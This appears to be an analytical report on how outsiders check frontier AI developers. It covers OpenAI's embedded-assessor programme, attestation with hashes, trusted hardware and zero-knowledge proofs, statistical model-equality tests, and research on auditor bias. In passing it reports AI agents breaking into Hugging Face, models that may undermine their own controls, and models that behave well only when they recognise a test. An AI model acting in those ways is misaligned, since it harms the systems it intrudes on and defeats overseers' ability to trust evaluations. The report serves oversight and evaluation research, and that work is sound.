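A reviewer who criticises a developer's case starts from the claims and evidence the developer chose. This is a good way to find weak arguments, and sometimes missing ones. For example, METR noticed that Anthropic's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, and that the report should have listed this assumption. But an experiment that the developer never ran, or ran and left out, is hard to notice. If the reviewer agrees with the case, that means roughly that they found no fatal flaw in it.

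Reviewers who build an independent case start with their own questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR ran its own evaluations, combined the results with public sources and wrote its own assessment of the risk. It examined each company as a whole rather than a single model, and it intends to repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a model release. METR was not fully independent, since it relied on the companies for much of its information about their internal practices and needed their approval to disclose non-public facts.

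A slide that says "METR agrees that the risk is low" could refer to METR's review of a developer's assessment or to METR's own evaluation of a model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* avoids this confusion by listing the two separately. It also marks whether each evaluation was done in partnership with the developer or without any company's involvement, as with the June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

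More independence requires more access. At the lowest level, outsiders use a model as any customer would. Evaluators with more access also get its raw reasoning, or a version without some of its safeguards. A company can also open its training records and earlier checkpoints, and at the highest level outsiders can see and do roughly what an employee can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this last level. A test of the final checkpoint comes too late to catch harm a model does inside the company during development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place where it uses a model, and testing the model alone will not reveal those.

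### Six days at OpenAI

Reviewers can run out of time even when they work inside a company. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site.

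The investigators had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators had original records, which auditors rank near the top as evidence, but for much of this material they depended on the agents' unreliable summaries. Investigators in this position can read a random sample of the records themselves and report how often the agents got them wrong. This check is unlikely to reveal a rare event that the agents missed, because the sample will probably miss it too.

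### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Details of the attack had already become public, and Anthropic had made a similar promise. OpenAI announced the first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Embedded assessors* are outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI chose four organisations, each with its own task and terms.

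| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
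| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are and what they cover | Six weeks; no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This is considerably more access than most outside testers have had. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions Apollo will investigate: whether training gives models a reason to subvert their controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can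 query checkpoints from the middle of training as well as the final model, so it could find out when a behaviour first appeared.

OpenAI controls much of what Apollo's assessors see. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

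Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI sees the final report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, including results on internal models that the public can't see.

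Under its agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what its researchers learn from conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitoring records, it can report the gap on that basis, subject to the rules on redactions. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

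The rule has a sensible purpose, since engineers can be wrong about what happened and a published rumour would be poor evidence. But it also allows one-sided checking. A company might confirm a reassuring remark the same afternoon, then spend weeks looking for a mistake in an awkward one. Apollo's right to report refusals makes one-sided checking riskier for OpenAI, though it would not expose a slow answer in the same way. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

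### What the critics say

Many AI safety researchers said the programme fell well short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a problem long before anyone puts it in a report.

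Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, argued that an investigation is not truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the investigators examine and sets different terms for each of them. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and thought the four organisations were well chosen. But he complained that the engagements were short and that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

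The organisations do not claim to have employee-level access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR had written in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

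Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed about six weeks earlier sharply criticised the structure, arguing that it makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. According to Mowshowitz, they had been closely involved in METR's report on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's account is right. Either way, Mowshowitz expects the dismissals to discourage other employees from speaking freely to assessors, which would make the approved interviews less informative.

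OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said the assessors have deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are examining.

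OpenAI's answer is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, and companies have secrets to protect. But it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier. Deep access to a few chosen systems also doesn't replace the freedom to look elsewhere, because the faults in earlier safety results were often in places nobody had thought to check. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the assessors knew what to ask for and OpenAI turns down few requests, the critics' worries about access will look less serious.

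## Technical proof that a result came from a given model and test

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, it had to trust OpenAI about which model was answering. Cryptography and special hardware can replace some of that trust by tying a result to a particular set of *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. This helps show that a result is authentic, but not that the test was good.

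### Why a model's name is not enough

In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update and reversed it within four days, but the model kept the same name throughout. Anyone who had tested it a week earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses this case to argue that a model's name does not identify one fixed system. The name refers to a service that combines weights with standing instructions, filters, settings and server software. The company can change any of these without changing the name, and may do so as part of ordinary maintenance.

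Ristea and Mavroudis divide a safety claim into two parts, that some system passed the test and that the name given still identifies that system. They call a claim "unbound" if nobody can tell from the name which system the testers examined. An unbound claim may be true of that system, but a customer can't tell whether it applies to the one they are using.

One of OpenAI's older APIs returns a code with each answer, which the company says identifies the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request from the same account to six model names over two months in 2026, and collected the codes from 69,600 answers. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of any name's answers. Four of the names included a date, which researchers often take to mean a fixed version, but these four each returned between 37 and 163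 different codes.

OpenAI does not publicly explain exactly what the code depends on. A new code might reflect only a different server or software version, so seeing 223 codes does not imply that there were as many sets of weights. But a code that changes this often gives an outsider little help in telling whether the weights or filters have changed.

### Hashes, signatures and a record of one test

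A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a large file from its hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights, and anyone who later receives the weights can check that they match.

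A *digital signature* shows who approved a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives everyone a public key. A program uses the private key to calculate a signature from the file, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if somebody has changed the file or signed it with a different key.

With these two tools, a company could keep the following record of the test behind the 98% slide.

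| Entry | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Whether the released model is the checkpoint in the record |
| Hash of the settings, including standing instructions and filters | Whether the product uses the same setup |
| Hash of the 500 requests | Whether anyone has added, removed or reworded a request |
| Hash of the scoring program | Whether a reviewer has received the same scorer |
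| The result (490 refusals) and a hash of the transcripts | Whether the transcripts a reviewer receives are the ones in the record |
| Time of the test | Whether the test came before or after a known change |
| Signature on all of the above | Who vouches for the record, and whether anyone has altered it since |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI models that help public agencies score grant applications. The record links the application, model, scoring rules and output, so that an appeal board can check which model and rules the agency used while the agency keeps both secret.

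Hashes show only whether two files are identical. Converting weights to another file format changes the hash as completely as retraining the model does, so a reader can't tell from a mismatch whether anything important has changed.

A bigger problem is that the company can put anything it likes in the record before signing it. An employee could load the wrong checkpoint, calculate the hash of the right one and sign the record in good faith. A record that the company fills in and signs itself is a company attestation in digital form. To rule out this kind of mistake, the machine that ran the test has to calculate the hash.

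### Running the test inside protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor. The hardware encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read the contents or change them unnoticed. The hardware can also issue a *hardware attestation*, a signed statement of what the processor has loaded.

Bicakci explains how someone elsewhere can check such a statement. The processor hashes the software it loads at the start and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The person checking confirms that the signature is valid, that the hash matches software they have approved, and that the statement includes a random number they just sent, which prevents anyone from passing off an old statement as new.

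Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety test around this hardware for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test secret so that nobody can train a model on it. The audit has four steps:

1. The protected environment starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of keys. It then publishes a hardware attestation that covers the image and the public key.
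2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer encrypts the weights, the auditor encrypts the questions and scoring code, and both send them in. Only the environment can decrypt them.
3. The environment hashes the weights and the test, then runs the test in a sealed-off area where faulty or malicious code can't interfere with the rest.
4. The environment publishes a single overall score, with an attestation that links it to the two hashes, in a public log. It then shuts down.

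According to the paper's text, the attestation in the last step covers the score and the hashes, but the published pseudocode passes only the hashes to the signing step. A working version would have to sign the score too, or someone could change it afterwards.

Customers use the model in another protected environment, which fetches the published attestations, hashes the weights the developer supplies, and shuts down if they don't match. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. If the model gives a dangerous answer, the customer can show a regulator the attestation as evidence that the audited model produced the answer.

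Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals. An attestation must identify the exact model (model verifiability) and the approved version of the test (audit verifiability). The weights and the test must stay secret (confidentiality), but the hashes and the instructions for building the software must be public (transparency). Nothing may carry over from one session to the next (statelessness). Customers must be able to confirm which model answered them (output verifiability).

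The design assumes two kinds of attacker. One controls the network and can intercept, change or fake messages, although the paper leaves out attacks that only block the service. The other controls the computer itself and can copy its memory, return it to an earlier state or deduce secrets from side effects such as timing. The protected hardware has to stop this second attacker, but the paper notes that researchers have broken such hardware before. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon for the prototype. An auditor could repeat the test on hardware from several makers and let readers choose which to believe, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the weights.

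The prototype ran on ordinary processors because the team's protected hardware had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that usually run AI models. The team tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected environment, $2.61 on a comparable unprotected processor and $0.12 on a GPU. At these prices, the protected environment costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the prototype's figure as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the unprotected processor.

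Even so, a small test is affordable. If the 500 answers behind the slide averaged 200 tokens each, the test would take about 15 hours and cost less than $6.

The model's size was a more serious obstacle. To fit it into memory, the team had to store its weights less precisely, which is called *quantisation*. Partly because of this lost precision, the quantised model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice test, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version on the GPU. In an optional first stage of the protocol, the protected environment quantises a model and attests that the quantised version came from the original, but this does not prove that the two versions behave alike.

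Newer hardware removes much of this difficulty. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that GPU protection adds less than 7% overhead when running an 8-billion-weight Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-weight one. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) said that protected GPUs could not work together on one model, which rules out the largest models. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that encrypts the links between several GPUs and attests to the processor and GPUs together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) nevertheless calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial. The remaining work seems to be mostly engineering and persuading companies to adopt the protection.

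### Attesting to what an agent did

Companies also keep signed records of what their AI agents do. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, compares these records to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes about its own flight. The crew may be honest, but they are the people whose conduct an investigator wants to examine. If someone secretly replaced the agent's model, the software could keep producing records with valid signatures. Sokolov proposes adding the equivalent of a flight recorder, built and sealed by someone other than the crew.

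The proposal uses a *trusted platform module*, a security chip that keeps a running hash of the software a computer loads, which here would include the model. When the agent finishes an action, a program hashes the outcome together with a random number from the reviewer. The chip then signs this hash along with its record of what the computer has loaded. The reviewer can check that the outcome came from that machine with that software loaded.

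Sokolov tried the method on four cases. The checking program returned "attested" for the right model with a new random number, "contested" when Sokolov changed the model's entry on the chip, and "expired" for an old signature with a new random number. It rejected the fourth case, in which Sokolov attached a different outcome to a valid signature.

Much of the experiment was simulated. Software imitated the chip, a made-up value replaced the hash of a real model, and Sokolov invented the agent's record. The checking program ran only some of the checks a full system would need. Sokolov presents the experiment as a demonstration that the steps fit together, not as a guarantee about real hardware.

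Even on a real chip, a reviewer could not always confirm the result by repeating the request, because models often generate text partly at random and a faithful rerun may give a different answer. The attestation shows which machine state the recorded result belongs to, but not that the model would produce it again.

### Proving a score without showing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. It relies on mathematics, so readers do not have to trust a hardware maker. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied such proofs to model evaluations, using a type that is short and quick to check.

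The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights but keeps the weights secret. For each test question, it then proves that it has weights matching that hash and that the model gives the stated answer when run with them. Readers can check all the proofs and add up the score themselves. With more work, the developer can combine the proofs into a single proof of the score that hides the individual answers. The proofs still reveal the model's general type.

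This shows that a model with that score exists, but customers also want to know that they are using that model. South and colleagues imagine an AI version of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which a vendor publishes safety results for a carefully trained version and sells another that performs better. They propose letting customers challenge any answer, after which the developer must prove that weights with the published hash can produce it. This doesn't prove that those weights produced the answer at the time, since the other version might have given the same one. But enough random challenges should catch a developer who regularly uses a different model.

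Readers also need some trust in how the system was set up. Before anyone can make proofs, somebody has to generate random values and then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could undermine the proofs. Many people usually contribute to this step, and it is secure if at least one of them destroys their part.

In 2024 the proofs took too much computation to be practical. South and colleagues tested a tiny language model with 250,000 weights, and each proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. A model that writes text needs a separate proof for every token, so proving the 100,000 tokens in the example test one after another would take almost nine years, although several machines could share the work.

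Proofs have since become much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system for language models, needs 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight per token for a model with about 32 billion weights. At that rate, proving 100,000 tokens would take 26 to 40 minutes.

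*Sable* does not yet offer zero knowledge, so a company could not rely on it to keep its weights secret. The paper reports that a rival, FlashProve, does offer this and reached a similar speed on a much larger model, counting only the weights that the model uses for each token. Both ran on powerful GPUs. On an ordinary processor, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took about 104 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, on just 16 tokens.

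*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a method that needs less computation. The developer commits to a complete record of the calculation, then reveals a small part of it for checking. Committing takes a few thousandths of a second, and checking takes about 12 thousandths. But the revealed part includes some of the model's weights, which a secretive company may not be willing to share.

### Comparing a served model with a known one

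Outsiders can also compare a service's answers with those of a model they already have, without the company's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* for companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves and test whether each company's version answered in the same way.

Two sets of answers from the same model will differ, because models choose words partly at random. The test therefore asks whether answers from the two sources differ from each other more than answers from a single source do. Its statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

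*D* = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

Here *a* is the average agreement between two answers from the original model, *b* is the same average for two answers from the service, and *c* is the average agreement between one answer from each. Gao and colleagues measured agreement by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token or character.

Suppose a prompt has a one-word answer. The original model outputs "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the service returns "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. Two answers from the original match with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.52, and one answer from each matches with probability 0.58. *D* is then 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58, or 0.18. If the two sources had the same output probabilities, *a*, *b* and *c* would be equal and *D* would be zero.

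With a limited number of answers, *D* will rarely be exactly zero even for identical models. To measure this chance variation, the researchers repeatedly compared the original model with itself. In their simulations, they reported a difference only when *D* was larger than in 95% of these comparisons, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected altered versions of a model 77.4% of the time. Most of the altered versions were quantised, and others carried a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that makes a company's output recognisable.

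The researchers then tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Eleven behaved differently from Meta's original. If all 31 had been faithful copies, we would expect fewer than one false alarm. Each test cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo, an entirely different model. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

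Later work found the test less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The test can also report a difference when a reputable company runs the right weights with different software. *DiFR* (2025) describes a newer test, which checks how highly a trusted copy of the model ranks the words the service chose. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the older statistic to an agent's choice of tools.

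People who hope for reassurance should be especially careful with these tests, because they want the test to find no difference, and even at the 77.4% detection rate it would miss more than one altered model in five. The tests also need a trustworthy reference. For a closed model, an outsider can usually compare the service only with its own earlier answers, which may show that something changed but not which version was safety-tested.

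Ristea and Mavroudis add that a company could learn which prompts outsiders use and adjust a new version to answer those prompts as the old one did. They suggest publishing some prompts and keeping others secret. If only the answers to the secret prompts change, the company may have adapted to the test.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can prove | Whom one must trust | Cost | Readiness |
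|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record signed by the company | Who vouches for the result, and that nobody has changed the record since | The company | Very low | Usable now |
| Hardware attestation | Which model and test ran in the protected environment | The hardware maker, and whoever checked the software | 2.2 times an unprotected processor in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues; under 7% extra on GPUs for an 8-billion-weight model in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* | Working prototypes; production use needs more engineering |
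| Zero-knowledge proof | That weights with a published hash can produce the stated answers | The mathematics, the proof software and, in some systems, the people who set it up | About 26 to 40 minutes for 100,000 tokens at the rate *Sable* reports, without hiding the weights | Research |
| Statistical comparison | That two sources probably behave differently, but not that they are the same model | Whoever supplies the reference answers | Under $1 per test for Gao and colleagues | Usable now, but can miss small changes |

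Ristea and Mavroudis recommend hardware attestation for regulators' decisions, where a company may have reasons to hide a change, and behavioural comparison for monitoring services between audits. For the manager with the 98% slide, even a record signed by the company would be a considerable improvement. Producing one takes almost no effort, and somebody would at least have to write down which checkpoint the team tested.

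### A genuine record of a bad test

All of these methods can produce a valid proof of a misleading result. If the scorer counts every apology as a refusal, a protected environment will run it as written and sign the 98% result. South and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could train a model specifically to do well on a benchmark, sell that model and pass every check. A signature also doesn't help if the model recognised the test and behaved well only for that reason.

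Some designs make these problems less likely. Attestable Audits keeps the questions secret from the developer, so the developer can't train on them unless it has already seen them. But secrecy also stops outsiders from reading the questions and judging their quality. Someone independent has to examine the test first and confirm that its hash matches the one in the record.

Selective reporting is harder to prevent. If the company ran the test six times and published only the best result, its signed record of that run would be accurate. The company could do this with any of these methods, because each authenticates a single result without revealing the others.

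### Logging every run in advance

A log of all runs can help with this if the company has to enter each run before it begins. Each entry would contain hashes of the weights, settings, test and scorer, as well as a hash of the previous entry. If anyone later deleted or changed an entry, the hashes would no longer match. The protected environment would not start without a matching entry, and would add the result at the end of the run.

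For the test behind the slide, the log would list six runs, one at 98% and five near 90%. Readers could then account for the number of tries, since a pass after several failures is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first try. Milgrom's sceptical buyer could also check much of the seller's claim to have reported everything.

Each run has to be logged before it starts, because a company that could make entries afterwards could record only the good run. Readers also need a rule for runs that are logged but have no result. If the first hundred answers look bad, somebody could stop the test and blame a crash. A strict rule would count every unfinished run as a failure unless an outsider had confirmed the cause.

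The public log in Attestable Audits records finished results but not test plans. Its assumptions also exclude attacks that block messages. A company that controlled the network connection might therefore be able to see a poor score and keep it out of the log.

Advance logging still misses anything the company does elsewhere. The company could copy the weights to an ordinary computer, try six sets of instructions there and log only a run with the best set. A secret test makes this harder, although the company could practise on similar questions. It could also test twenty slightly different checkpoints once each. The log would show all twenty runs, but each would have a different hash, and a careless reader might not realise that they were twenty tries with nearly the same model.

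The person who runs the log could also show different versions to different people, so independent organisations need to keep copies and compare them. Somebody also has to read the log, because a manager who is pleased with the 98% may see that the record has a valid signature and never look up the other five runs.

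## How payment, access and deadlines affect checking

Whether anyone looks up the other five runs depends partly on who pays them, how much time they have, and what they could lose by reporting a bad finding. The clearest experiments on this come from other kinds of inspection, where researchers could change the inspectors' pay and compare their reports with the truth.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

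Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit emissions measurements taken by outside auditors. For many years, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether auditors would report differently if the plants no longer chose and paid them.

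The four economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants for two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and made four changes there:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, a step called a *back-check*.
4. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to how accurate the back-checks showed their readings to be.

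The other plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a limit. Plants under the new rules then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely emissions vary from plant to plant), with most of the drop at the dirtiest plants.

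Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one, so bad auditors alone don't explain the old system's failures. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

The economists introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show clearly how much each one contributed. Random assignment stops a plant from hiring the most lenient auditor. But an auditor who expects no back-check could still save time by inventing the readings, much as the workers at Sellafield did.

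The experiment also gives little evidence of what the auditors believed. When so many readings fall just under a limit, the people reporting them probably know the readings are false. To find out whether payment can bias someone who is trying to be honest, researchers have to ask for a private opinion as well as a public one.

### When a paid role changes a private opinion

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave participants information about a company for sale and assigned them to the buyer's or the seller's side. Participants first gave a public valuation, then a private one that earned a reward if it came close to the valuation of impartial experts. People on the seller's side valued the company more highly both in public and in private, even though bias in the private valuation could only cost them money. The researchers concluded that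 the participants believed their own biased valuations.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which people acting as the seller's auditors gave private valuations that averaged 30% higher than those of people acting as the buyer's auditors. It also describes a study in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside investor, even though they had no real client and no fee at stake. Professional knowledge apparently did not protect these auditors from bias, so it may not protect AI evaluators either.

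Many organisations respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested how disclosure affects advice in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, where people guessed the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advisers who had examined it up close. Advisers who were paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average, while those paid more for high guesses suggested about $20. Advisers paid more for high guesses suggested about $24 when they knew the guessers had been told about this incentive.

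Disclosure raised the advice by about $4. The guesses rose by a little over $1, so the guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. The researchers suggest that disclosure can make advisers feel freer to exaggerate, and that people who hear about a conflict have no good way to tell how much it has changed the advice.

Unlike an adviser whom the guesser will never meet again, an AI evaluator has a reputation to protect, and it can publish transcripts and methods that let readers check its work. Disclosure is also necessary for deciding who should do a review. But a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at the company still doesn't know how much less to trust its findings.

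### Launch dates, shares and shared denial

Company staff usually have stronger reasons than outsiders to want a good result, and they often have less time. *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical team that planned to run a test ten times. Technical faults spoil three of the runs, everyone else is ready to launch, and the team reports the result over five runs instead of starting again. The author finds this understandable in the chaotic weeks before a release. But there are 21 ways to choose five of the seven good runs, and a hurried team could easily choose a flattering set without intending to.

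Many employees also own company shares, which may lose value if a launch is delayed. Barron's experiment suggests that money alone may not bias people's beliefs very much. But the success of their colleagues' work also depends on the launch, and the economist Roland Bénabou has explained how a group in that position can come to ignore bad news together.

In *Groupthink* (2013), Bénabou models people who work on a shared project and receive news about whether it is any good. Each person decides whether to accept the news or explain it away, and then whether to keep working. Leaving aside the cost of the work, a person's final payoff is

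*θ* × [*α* × *e* + (1 − *α*) × *E*]

Here *θ* is the value of the project, which is negative if the project does harm. The variable *e* is 1 if the person keeps working on it and 0 if they stop, and *E* is the share of colleagues who keep working. The parameter *α* is how much the person's payoff depends on their own work rather than their colleagues'. People also feel good or bad about the payoff they expect, which gives them a reason to avoid believing bad news.

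Suppose the news is bad, with *θ* = −10 and *α* = 0.2. An engineer who accepts the news stops working on the project. If all the colleagues accept it too, they also stop, and the engineer expects a payoff of zero. If they all ignore it and carry on, the engineer expects −8 and can do nothing about it. The truth is much more unpleasant in the second case, so the engineer is more tempted to explain it away. Each person who does so makes it harder for the next one to face the facts. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion".

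Denial spreads in this way only if it hurts other people. If colleagues' work is still worth something when the news is bad, their optimism makes the truth easier to bear, and denial tends to limit itself. Bénabou also shows that in a hierarchy, denial and realism both spread downwards, because a leader's decisions affect everyone else's payoff.

If the model is right, staff at AI companies will find it easier to admit a bad result when they know it will stop a launch than when the launch will go ahead anyway. An executive who delays one release because of a failed test may therefore make the next failure easier to report. But this is a theory, and people may also stay quiet for simpler reasons, such as fear, even when they see the problem clearly. Two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated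 with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

### What AI evaluators depend on

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR takes no fee from the companies it evaluates and relies on donations. But it needs access to unreleased models, which only the companies can give, and it uses their products for free. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites a METR disclosure that these arrangements give it an incentive to keep a cordial relationship with AI companies. METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with company employees.

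Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to avoid annoying a company that can give access to a different evaluator next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

METR has still published findings that a company would probably have preferred not to see published. It reviewed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data as the company prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much its AI development was speeding up. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings. He also acknowledged that the redactions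 made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. An incentive to be cordial evidently doesn't stop METR from criticising a company, but it could still affect which questions METR asks, and a published report wouldn't show that.

The consulting firm Accenture has a more ordinary commercial conflict. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would provide embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Accenture was already working with a different part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools, which might be harder to sell if the evaluators found a serious fault. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in the two companies' press releases.

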